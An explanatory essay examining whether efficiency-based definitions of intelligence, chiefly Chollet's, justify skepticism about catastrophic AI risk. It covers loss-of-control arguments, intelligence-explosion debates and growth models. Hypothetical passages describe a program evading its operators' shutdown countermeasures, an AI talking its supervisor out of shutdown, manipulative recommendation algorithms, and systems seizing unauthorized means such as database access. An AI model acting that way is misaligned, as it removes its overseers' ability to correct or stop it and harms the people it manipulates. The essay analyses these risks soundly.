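# Efficiency-based theories of intelligence as grounds for skepticism about catastrophic AI risk

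## What efficiency-based definitions of intelligence say

Efficiency-based definitions measure intelligence by how much new skill a system gains relative to the practice and prior knowledge it needs. Under such a definition, an AI program can outplay every human at chess and still have almost no intelligence if it needed an enormous amount of practice or hand-written knowledge to do so. The best-known such definition comes from François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, who published it in 2019 while working at Google.

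Chollet and some others draw conclusions about safety from this definition. Many AI researchers worry that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over events. Efficiency-based skeptics answer that present systems are stores of skill, closer to tools than to minds. Some opponents reply that a store of skill can do plenty of harm. Others accept the definition but fear the efficient learners that developers may build next. Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from failing to distinguish whether a system is intelligent under some definition, whether it is capable, and whether it is dangerous.

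### Performance and efficiency

The disagreement over what "intelligence" means is older than computers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychology, including H. Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity" and a 1921 definition by V. A. C. Henmon that also counts the knowledge a person already has. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast and adapts easily, but the adult can do far more and avoids mistakes the child would make. A performance-based definition, which counts only what a system can do, favors the adult, while an efficiency-based one may well favor the child.

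Legg and Hutter's own proposal is the standard performance-based definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where π is the agent, μ is one environment out of the set E of all computable ones, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight and simple environments count most. Deep Blue, the IBM machine built for chess, gets a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing in the others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes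 the attempt to tie intelligence to decision making across many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weights.

This measure partly reflects an agent's ability to learn, because the agent has to find out for itself what brings reward in each environment. Legg and Hutter remark that coping with a hard problem at once is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. But the measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible future before each move and could never run on a real computer.

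The computer scientist Pei Wang argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that that omission misses the point of the concept. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system in this sense has finite memory and speed, and it faces tasks that can arrive at any moment, with deadlines, on any subject. It therefore cannot rely on a ready procedure and has to do its best with its past experience. The opposite of intelligence, on this account, is a fixed ability, which is called instinct in animals and computation in machines. Wang accepts that an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and that an engineer who already has a good design for a specific job should use it instead of an intelligent system.

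Another version comes from the study of complex systems. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". They compare mathematicians with calculators. A gifted mathematician is often rather poor at calculation, but has a modest set of basic ideas and applies them by analogy in different fields, as physicists extended the inverse square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic but cannot connect them or adapt them to anything else. Krakauer and colleagues find no proof so far that large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, have the mathematician's kind of intelligence. They also expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones,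 as calculators have exceeded human arithmetic for over a century.

These definitions differ in which resources they count. Wang treats knowledge and computing time as scarce. Krakauer and colleagues add energy and the number of separate ideas a solver needs. Chollet counts information and leaves computing time and energy out of his formula, though he allows that one could add them. A system could be efficient with one of these resources and inefficient with another, so calling it "inefficient" is ambiguous unless the resource is specified.

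### Chollet's formula

Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* criticizes AI researchers for comparing programs with people at fixed tasks, often board games or video games. It argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a program any level of skill at a fixed task, so the score reflects the developer's resources more than the system's ability to generalize. The paper proposes measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how much new skill a system gains across a range of tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, with more credit for unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on Chollet's test puzzles, has adopted this measure and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

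In words, intelligence is the average, over the tasks in the scope, of skill multiplied by generalization difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience. In symbols, for systems that must reach a set level of skill at each task, and with the notation slightly simplified:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

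T is a task, θ is the level of skill required at it, and ω is a weight that puts skills at different tasks on a common scale. C is a curriculum, a possible course of training that would bring the system to the required level, and p is the probability of that curriculum.

*Scope* is the set of tasks on which systems are compared. Chollet thinks intelligence exists only relative to a scope, and that human intelligence is general only across the kinds of problems humans can encounter and learn to handle.

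*Priors* (P) are what the system knows about a task before it starts to learn. Chollet measures them by how much having the untrained system shortens the description of a good solution. They are in the denominator because a program doesn't have to learn a solution that an engineer has written into it.

*Experience* (E) is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Repeating a lesson that the system has already learned adds nothing to E, but a system that needs many repetitions to learn something useful accumulates a large E.

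*Generalization difficulty* (GD) measures, from 0 to 1, how far the test departs from the training. It is the proportion of a good test solution that is missing from the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If that program already suffices for the test, the difficulty is 0 and the system earns no credit for that task, however well it scores.

These terms can sharply distinguish two systems that perform equally well. Suppose A and B both learn to find faults in the control software of power stations, and each finds 90 of the 100 faults in a test. A practiced for 10 hours and B for 10,000. Both started with built-in knowledge equivalent to 90 hours of practice. A had seen little that resembled the test, while B had practiced on close copies of most of it. The example uses hours as a crude substitute for Chollet's units of information.

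| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Priors, in hours of practice | 90 | 90 |
| Experience, in hours | 10 | 10,000 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Faults × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.72 | 0.0009 |

A is roughly 800 times as intelligent as B on this task. About a hundredfold of that comes from the difference in practice hours, and the rest comes from the unfamiliarity of the test. The shared priors narrow the gap, since the hours alone would have made a thousandfold difference if neither had built-in knowledge. But a station manager who wants faults repaired has no reason to prefer A, and neither does a saboteur who wants faults to exploit. The difference matters when the station replaces its software with something unfamiliar, because A may need another few hours of practice while B may need thousands.

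Nobody can compute the formula exactly, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Legg and Hutter name the same drawback in their own measure. The formula may also not capture the whole concept of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, treats skill-acquisition efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, makes a similar complaint about Wang's definition and proposes a slightly larger role for success at tasks, partly because people call human experts intelligent for what they can do.

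### Fluid intelligence and crystallized expertise

Chollet's distinction draws on an older one from psychology. In the early 1940s, Raymond Cattell argued that a single general ability could not account for how adults perform on intelligence tests. As people age, they tend to get worse at unfamiliar abstract problems but keep their vocabulary and trained judgment. Cattell therefore distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems for which one has no stored method, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill one has already acquired (here called crystallized expertise). Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern, mostly test fluid intelligence, while vocabulary tests mostly test crystallized expertise.

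In people, fluid intelligence and expertise are connected because a person has to use the first to build up the second, so an examination can serve as a rough test of both. This assumes, as Wang explains, that humans start with fairly similar innate abilities, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. The connection doesn't have to hold for computers, because a developer can design or train a system for an IQ test that can neither do nor learn anything else. Legg and Hutter had made nearly the same point in 2007, imagining a machine that consists only of separate algorithms, one for each common type of question.

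### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, a test designed to restore the link. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. In one puzzle, the inputs show green outlines on a black background, and in the outputs yellow fills every area that a green line completely encloses. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the whole output, with every cell correct.

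Several design features make memorization less useful. Chollet made the puzzles by hand and gave each its own rule, so solving one helps only a little with the next. He kept part of the set private, which stops developers from training on those answers. The puzzles require only the basic knowledge that young children have about objects, counting, simple geometry and purposeful movement. In the formula's terms, Chollet tried to hold priors roughly equal between humans and machines, limit task-specific experience to a few examples, and make generalization difficulty high.

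Chollet could not rule out every way of scoring well on ARC without the ability it is meant to measure. A developer can generate very large numbers of similar puzzles and train a system on them, which makes it more likely that a hidden puzzle resembles something the system has seen. This is partly why a puzzle score needs interpretation. As models' scores on the older puzzles have climbed, the organizers have moved on to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

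### From a definition to a claim about danger

AI could cause catastrophic harm in two different ways. In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and an AI system helps, for instance with designing a weapon or attacking a computer network. The usual measure is misuse uplift, which is how much the system's help increases the person's ability to cause harm. In a loss of control, the system acts against its operators' wishes, and they cannot correct or stop it.

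Many accounts of how humans might lose control of AI draw on an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a still better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's description of the machine is performance-based, since it specifies what the machine can do but sets no condition on how it learned.

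The skeptical inference from "this system is not intelligent", in the efficiency-based sense, to "this system is not catastrophically dangerous" has a gap. A large denominator alone can produce a low result in Chollet's formula, as it nearly does for system B, however high the system's skill is. The denominator reflects how the system acquired its skill, and a cyberattack does the same damage whether the attacking program took 10 hours or 10,000 to learn how to carry it out. A high result doesn't show that a system is dangerous either, since an infant learns efficiently but can do very little.

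Wang reaches different conclusions about superintelligence under different definitions of intelligence, though the choice of definition does not change what machines can do. If intelligence means the set of problems a system can solve, Wang writes, it is possible or even inevitable that machines will become more intelligent than humans. If it means a set of principles for adapting, there is no room for a "superintelligence" beyond human comprehension, although machines that follow those principles may still be more powerful than people at some problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky also defines intelligence by efficiency, yet he is one of the best-known writers to warn of human extinction from AI.

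The skeptics' conclusion therefore also requires the premise that causing a catastrophe takes more skill-acquisition efficiency than the systems in question have. This is a claim about weapons, computer networks and the people who defend them, and it could be true. The most plausible argument for it is based on coverage, the share of the situations a system will meet that resemble its training closely enough for stored skill to work. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with almost no intelligence by Chollet's or Wang's standard, or even by Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

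People trying to stop an attack or shut down a machine change the conditions it faces, and a system that can only repeat what it has practiced may then fail. How much protection this offers depends on how much of the situation the training already covered and on who is there to adapt. In a loss of control, the system would have to cope with its operators' countermeasures by itself, whereas in misuse a human attacker can improvise and give the system only the tasks it already knows.

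## The view that skilled systems without intelligence stay controllable

The skeptics' first argument builds on the advantage that adaptable people have over a machine that can only repeat what it has practiced. It concerns loss of control, so it could succeed even if the same machine were very useful to a criminal. Step by step, it runs:

1. A skilled system without intelligence is a fixed program. It stores skill during training and gains none afterwards.
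2. A fixed program fails in situations that differ enough from its training.
3. To escape human correction, a system has to cope with such situations, because the people trying to stop it keep changing the conditions.
4. A system's goals come from the people who build and use it. Intelligence doesn't supply any.
5. Therefore, skilled systems without intelligence remain tools, which people can correct or switch off.

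The first three premises are reasons to think the system would be unable to resist correction for long, whatever its goals. The fourth is a reason to think it would have no motive to resist, since it would have no purposes of its own to defend. Either argument could support the conclusion without the other, so an opponent has to answer both.

Suppose a company's purchasing program starts placing orders that nobody wants, and a manager cancels its password. The program may have a stored response, such as asking another department for a new password. The manager then warns the other departments, asks the bank to block payments and finally disconnects the server. If the program can handle any single move 90% of the time, and the moves are independent, its chance of getting past 20 of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Running many copies of the program would not help much, since they share the same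 gaps and a move that stops one will probably stop the rest. But a program that can handle each move 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting past all 20, so the argument depends heavily on how reliably the program can respond to each move.

### Which premises Chollet states

Premise 1 is close to the theory behind Chollet's formula, which separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games counts as the intelligent system, and the finished network as the skill program. Chollet describes the skill program as a frozen version of the system's abilities at one task, though he lets it keep a working memory and adapt somewhat within that task. *On a measure of intelligence* quotes an interview in which he makes the same distinction, calling intelligence a process and skill its output.

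He also holds a version of premise 2. According to the summary of *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Chollet thinks large language models have "near-zero intelligence" because real intelligence means handling new situations. He accepts that stored skill can handle some novelty. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs can sort photographs it has never seen, and Chollet counts this as a weak kind of generalization. In 2019, he doubted that even the most advanced systems could handle situations their creators had not foreseen across a whole field of activity, such as driving or housework.

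Premise 3 is a reconstruction. Chollet's conclusion requires something like it, because a system that fails only in unfamiliar situations is still a threat if it can escape control by familiar means. The premise depends on how operators behave and how well they have secured their computers, so his theory of intelligence cannot establish it.

Chollet states part of premise 4. According to the podcast's summary, he argues that intelligence is just a tool for turning information into useful models and that what matters is how people use it. He likewise assumes in his formal theory that an intelligent system aims to produce skilled programs, and doesn't explain why it would. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected people to spend more and more of their effort writing objective functions, the formulas that specify what a learning system should maximize or minimize,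 and that "loss function engineer" would probably become a job title. But then builders set the goals, and they may not have users' interests at heart. Chollet told Fridman that he would like users to set the goals of the algorithms that choose their news, but that this would probably never happen.

The word "tool" is used in two different claims here. In the 2024 summary it describes intelligence itself, so premise 4 should reassure people about highly intelligent systems as much as about unintelligent ones, and it doesn't depend on language models having near-zero intelligence. Premises 1 to 3 are reassuring only until someone builds a system that can handle new situations, so a skeptic who relies on them rather than on premise 4 has a reason to worry about future research.

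Chollet's statements in 2019 were more cautious than the argument's conclusion. Fridman suggested that losing control of algorithms would be enough to cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war, without any robot takeover. Chollet agreed that some trends were concerning, and said that nobody could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years.

### Tool AI and the pressure toward agents

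An older debate bears on premise 4. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute, a research group trying to prevent AI catastrophe, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but does nothing if the driver ignores its advice.

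Karnofsky's tool, unlike the skeptics', can have any level of intelligence. It is safe because a person decides whether to act on its calculations. This gives premise 4 some support, but only as long as people choose to keep that decision for themselves.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will not choose to keep AI systems as tools that wait for instructions. His economic reason is that a human who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so firms that let their systems act alone will beat firms that don't. His technical reason is that a system learns better when it can choose its own actions, including which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. *AGI isn’t just a technology* endorses Gwern's case and adds that systems solve problems better when they can set explicit sub-goals, because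 they can then work backward from the intended result and divide the problem into parts.

Even if premise 4 is true of final goals, it leaves open what a system will do to reach them. A user who asks for a market report by Friday has chosen the final goal, but the system may choose the sub-goals, such as getting into a database the user never mentioned. Many writers on AI risk hold that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including resources and continued operation. This claim is known as instrumental convergence.

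*Tools want to become agents* goes further, arguing that for many goals, the best plan a tool could recommend is one that turns the tool into an agent. This might be an unstated side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would amount to much the same thing. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky, whose tool could be a brilliant planner. It is weaker against the efficiency-based skeptics, because a system would need to predict how people would react to an unprecedented plan, and according to premise 2, stored skill can't do this.

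Gwern was largely right about the economics. Developers now sell language models as agents that write software, browse the web and operate other programs for hours without anyone approving each step. But an agent can still be a fixed program. A thermostat, for example, acts without approval and is easy to control. The trend toward agents therefore refutes the idea that AI systems will only give advice, but it doesn't undermine premises 1 to 3.

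### Drexler's distinction between learning and competence

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) gives a different reason to expect that fixed programs will stay controllable. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Like Legg and Hutter, he contrasts a child's capacity to learn with an adult expert's competence. An expert given a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still produce brilliant solutions, and everyone would still recognize the intelligence in them.

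Software developers routinely stop a system from learning while keeping its skills, which in a person would take a drug or an injury. They can release each version of an AI system as a fixed, stable object, which is easier to predict and constrain than one that keeps changing. They can also pool the experience of many copies, train an improved version in one place, test it and send it out as a download. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to shape behavior, no longer need any reward after training. Drexler thinks that people who overlook this separation between learning and skill imagine every competent system as one that keeps changing, and is therefore potentially unstable and hard to understand.

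He thus accepts premise 1 but does not need premise 2. His systems might perform at a superintelligent level, and his case for control would hold even if they handled unfamiliar situations perfectly well. His argument depends on dividing the work into services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client. One service might design an aircraft, a second criticize the design and a third predict whether people would approve of it. General intelligence, meaning the ability to develop new capabilities, would belong to a pool of development services rather than to any single agent.

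Drexler also disagrees with Gwern about where competition leads. He maintains that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value, because AI systems provide value through services, and that competitive pressure gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. This is a prediction about what companies and governments will find worthwhile. It allows for extensive automation of tasks, as long as humans keep the larger decisions. Drexler concedes that the services could empower bad actors and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. The systems he describes stay controllable because of how people organize them, so they could become unsafe if a developer organized them differently.

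Pooled learning also complicates premise 1, because developers can add skills between releases even if each release is frozen. If one copy of a system fails in an unfamiliar situation in March, its developer can train the April version on that failure, and every copy of that version then has the new skill. Humans still decide what goes into each version, so this doesn't give the system a way to escape them. But this year's version may have been trained on the countermeasures that worked against last year's.

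### Chollet's exception

Chollet himself has described a serious danger from systems that he would not call intelligent. In *What worries me about AI* (2018), he warned that the algorithms behind social media could manipulate whole populations. A social network observes what its users read, write and like, and also decides what they see next. With this access, an algorithm can repeatedly estimate a user's current state of mind, show them something, measure the reaction and adjust, until the user moves toward the desired opinion.

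The essay describes several ways the algorithm can shift a user's opinions. It can show a view alongside symbols of a group the user identifies with. It can show the user's post only to people who will applaud it or, to discourage the user from repeating the opinion, only to people who will attack it. It can make a minority view look popular by filling the feed with posts from friends who agree with it. It can also choose an argument that has already worked on people with a similar psychological profile.

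Chollet did not think all recommendation software was dangerous. In his view, a product must meet most of four conditions to pose the threat: it both observes users and chooses what they see, it takes up hours of their day, it has a social component, and its owner profits from manipulating them. He thought search engines were much safer, partly because users can easily switch to a competitor. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google* reports his view that Facebook was unique. Chollet worked for Google at the time. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech* called his distinction between Facebook and other companies weak and said he underestimated how hard it is to change people's minds.

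Algorithms can cause harm that no one intends. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet said that algorithms with no political aim already had dangerous effects, because they maximize engagement and invented news often gets more clicks than real news. He proposed that "the user should stay fully in control of the algorithm's objectives", a line from the essay that *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* quotes.

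Strictly speaking, the newsfeed is consistent with the controllable-tool argument, because the company that runs the algorithm can still change it or switch it off. But the people it harms don't control it, and the case shows that the company's control may do little to protect them.

It also shows that premise 2 gives no protection when the target stays the same, because stored skill is then enough. Chollet calls the human mind a "static, vulnerable system" whose weaknesses nobody can patch. If so, a manipulative algorithm doesn't need to adapt to anything very new, because the weaknesses it exploited last year are still there.

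Premise 3 has the same problem, because operators are people too. A system that could talk its supervisor out of a shutdown would not have to survive 20 countermeasures. If Chollet is right about the mind, the supervisor would remain a familiar target even if the passwords kept changing. If The Verge is right that minds are hard to change, a system would gain much less from persuasion. A method that shifts the average opinion of a large population may still fail with one person whose job is to be suspicious.

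### The premise that carries the weight

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim that stored skill fails in unfamiliar situations. If that premise holds strongly enough, people could stop even a system with bad goals and complete freedom to act. Premise 4 cannot replace it, because a system may choose harmful means to a harmless goal, and AI systems have sometimes acted without their operators' authorization. Premise 1 matters only because of premise 2, since a fixed program is not controllable if it can deal with whatever its operators try.

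Results on Chollet's own puzzles soon complicated the premise. On December 20, 2024, about six weeks after the MLST interview appeared, he announced that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 87.5% on the original ARC-AGI test, using a great deal of computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Chollet said o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way he had not seen in earlier models of the GPT family. A skeptic can correctly reply that a grid puzzle has clear rules and a single right answer, while an operator trying to stop a machine may do almost anything. But premise 2 then becomes a matter of degree. It depends on how far a situation can depart from the training before the system fails, and whether operators can push it that far in time.

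No definition of intelligence can settle this. The margin shrinks if systems become better at adapting or if developers widen the training, though researchers disagree about whether training could ever cover nearly everything. If wider training took a purchasing program from coping with 90% of its manager's moves to coping with 99%, an efficiency-based measure might still show no progress.

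## The view that an intelligence explosion cannot happen

AI systems could broaden their skills much faster if they took over the research themselves. I. J. Good expected this feedback to end in an intelligence explosion. Chollet argued against the idea in a late 2017 essay, two years before he published his formula. The essay was originally titled "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" and now has the milder title "The implausibility of intelligence explosion".

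The change of title matters because "impossible" and "slow" are different claims. If AI systems can't improve AI systems beyond some modest point, nobody needs to prepare for the result. If they can, but only gradually, people have more time to prepare, but the resulting machines may be just as powerful.

Three replies appeared within weeks. Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticized). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was scathing about the essay in his blog post *Quickies*. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, expected to dislike the essay after reading Aaronson but agreed with parts of it.

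### No free lunch

Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that humans are specialized in being human just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. This idea later became the "scope" in his formula.

Aaronson called the theorem trivial and wrote that using it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with it by means of coin flips. Suppose a coin may be biased, and nobody knows by how much. A rule due to Laplace estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

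$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A simpler rule that always gives 73% is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin, and it can also adapt to one that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still and will notice when heads and tails strictly alternate, while Laplace's rule keeps predicting about 50%.

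This learning would not help in a universe where every sequence of flips was equally likely, because a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The theorem gives such patternless worlds the same weight as ours, which is full of regularities, so it doesn't rule out a method that beats chance on a very wide range of real problems.

Chollet could answer that a wide range of problems is still not every problem, and Yudkowsky would agree. But Good's feedback loop requires only a machine that is good at AI research, and a specialized one might be enough.

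### Bodies and upbringing

Chollet then asks what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. He doubts that it would survive more than a few days, because human brains come with built-in assumptions about grasping hands and eyes on a moving head. He adds that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to civilization. He argues that if intelligence depends this much on a body and a culture, nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone.

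Yudkowsky replies that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, as they have learned to fly airplanes. As for the feral children, our ancestors always grew up among other people, so there was no selection for a brain that could develop without them. That doesn't show that an engineer couldn't build one, since engineers build wheels and no animal evolved them.

He also separates the claim that a learner needs some experience from the claim that it needs a lot of time. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind had announced a few weeks earlier. Human players depend on teachers and a vast number of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human after three days.

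By Chollet's later formula, AlphaGo Zero is not very intelligent, because it needed millions of games. But a computer can play millions of games in three days, so low skill-acquisition efficiency slows a system down only where practice is slow or expensive. Go is an easy case because it has fixed rules and an obvious winner, but AI research may be closer to Go than most work is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) points out that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slower and costlier experiments. The need for an environment might therefore confine an explosion to software for a while, but it doesn't prevent one from starting there.

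### Geniuses and civilizations

Chollet argues that if the brain determined what a person can achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great open problems and take over the world, which they mostly don't do. Barak agrees, saying that some individuals have profoundly changed history but rarely through intelligence alone, and he mentions the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. Aaronson offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

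Even without the counterexamples, the inference from human IQ to much greater intelligence is weak, because human brains are nearly alike. Yudkowsky notes that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and that nobody could have learned whether humans would reach the Moon by studying the cleverest chimpanzees. The IQ evidence suggests that small differences in ability bring modest rewards, but there is no human evidence about very large differences.

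Chollet next argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. No person has ever designed a mind greater than their own. A civilization may do so over centuries, but he expects the resulting AIs to be no more able to do so than any single human is.

Yudkowsky answers that one machine can outdo a civilization at a particular problem, as Deep Blue did at chess, and that human groups combine their abilities badly. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum with help from four chess masters.

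A better reply is that a developer with one capable system can run many copies of it to do research, rather than relying on the single machine I. J. Good described. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) per day, and that a model generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. If the token count per task is wrong by a factor of ten, the equivalent could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

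The estimate assumes that the systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, so it describes a possible future. But a workforce of that size, with shared notes and tools, would be more like Chollet's civilization than a lone genius. Barak similarly argues that even average simulated people would speed up science if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough.

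### Linear science

Chollet observes that feedback loops are common. Better robots build better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and money earns money. None of these loops explodes, because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck or rivals push back. He regards science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and thinks it has made roughly linear progress even though the effort going into it has grown exponentially. Physics, for example, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950.

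Yudkowsky rejects the general rule because the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite wars, bad government and scarce resources. He broadly agrees with Chollet that science has not accelerated recently, but he blames bureaucracy, which a single machine would not have. Barak disagrees with Chollet and argues that science has accelerated, because scientists use each advance to make the next. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, which physicists now use in their work.

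Nobody has a unit for measuring progress in physics, so this disagreement is hard to settle directly. Productivity figures from narrower fields are more useful, and they support Chollet's claim that research gets harder.

### Thorstad's independent case

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gathers such figures, and his case doesn't depend on Chollet's theory of intelligence. He grants that machines may have general intelligence and may approach the human level. What he doubts is that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four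 further reasons to doubt it:

- Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest stay as they were, the process is only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits close off some routes. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
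- Exponential growth in computing power has brought, at best, linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

The last item is less damaging than it looks, because chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in points but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who claims that intelligence grows slowly therefore has to choose a scale first, and the answer may depend on that choice. Thorstad could fairly make the same point to his opponents, and he does ask them to specify what they think will explode.

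Thorstad claims only that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't yet given good enough arguments for it, not that it is physically impossible. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, defends a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. According to the abstract, the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. The reply also offers a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Models of this kind already include Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, so they can show how much difference it makes.

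### When growth accelerates

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains how it applies to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of computing power can perform, and let L be the amount of research effort. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

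The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down as A rises. This is the pattern that Chollet and Thorstad see in science. But suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

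$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth now accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows two cases, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
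| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 21 months |
| Time until A has grown a thousandfold | 3.7 years | 10 years |
| Time until A has grown a millionfold | 5.6 years | 50 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so evidence that they do cannot be used to determine which column applies. That depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. The second column shows the continually slowing progress that skeptics expect, but software in that column still improves a thousandfold in a decade.

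Chollet claims that science makes only linear progress despite exponentially growing effort. In this model, if that progress meant linear gains in A, the returns would fall toward zero and no explosion could follow. If the linear scale instead measures the logarithm of A, as Elo points might, the returns could be above or below 1.

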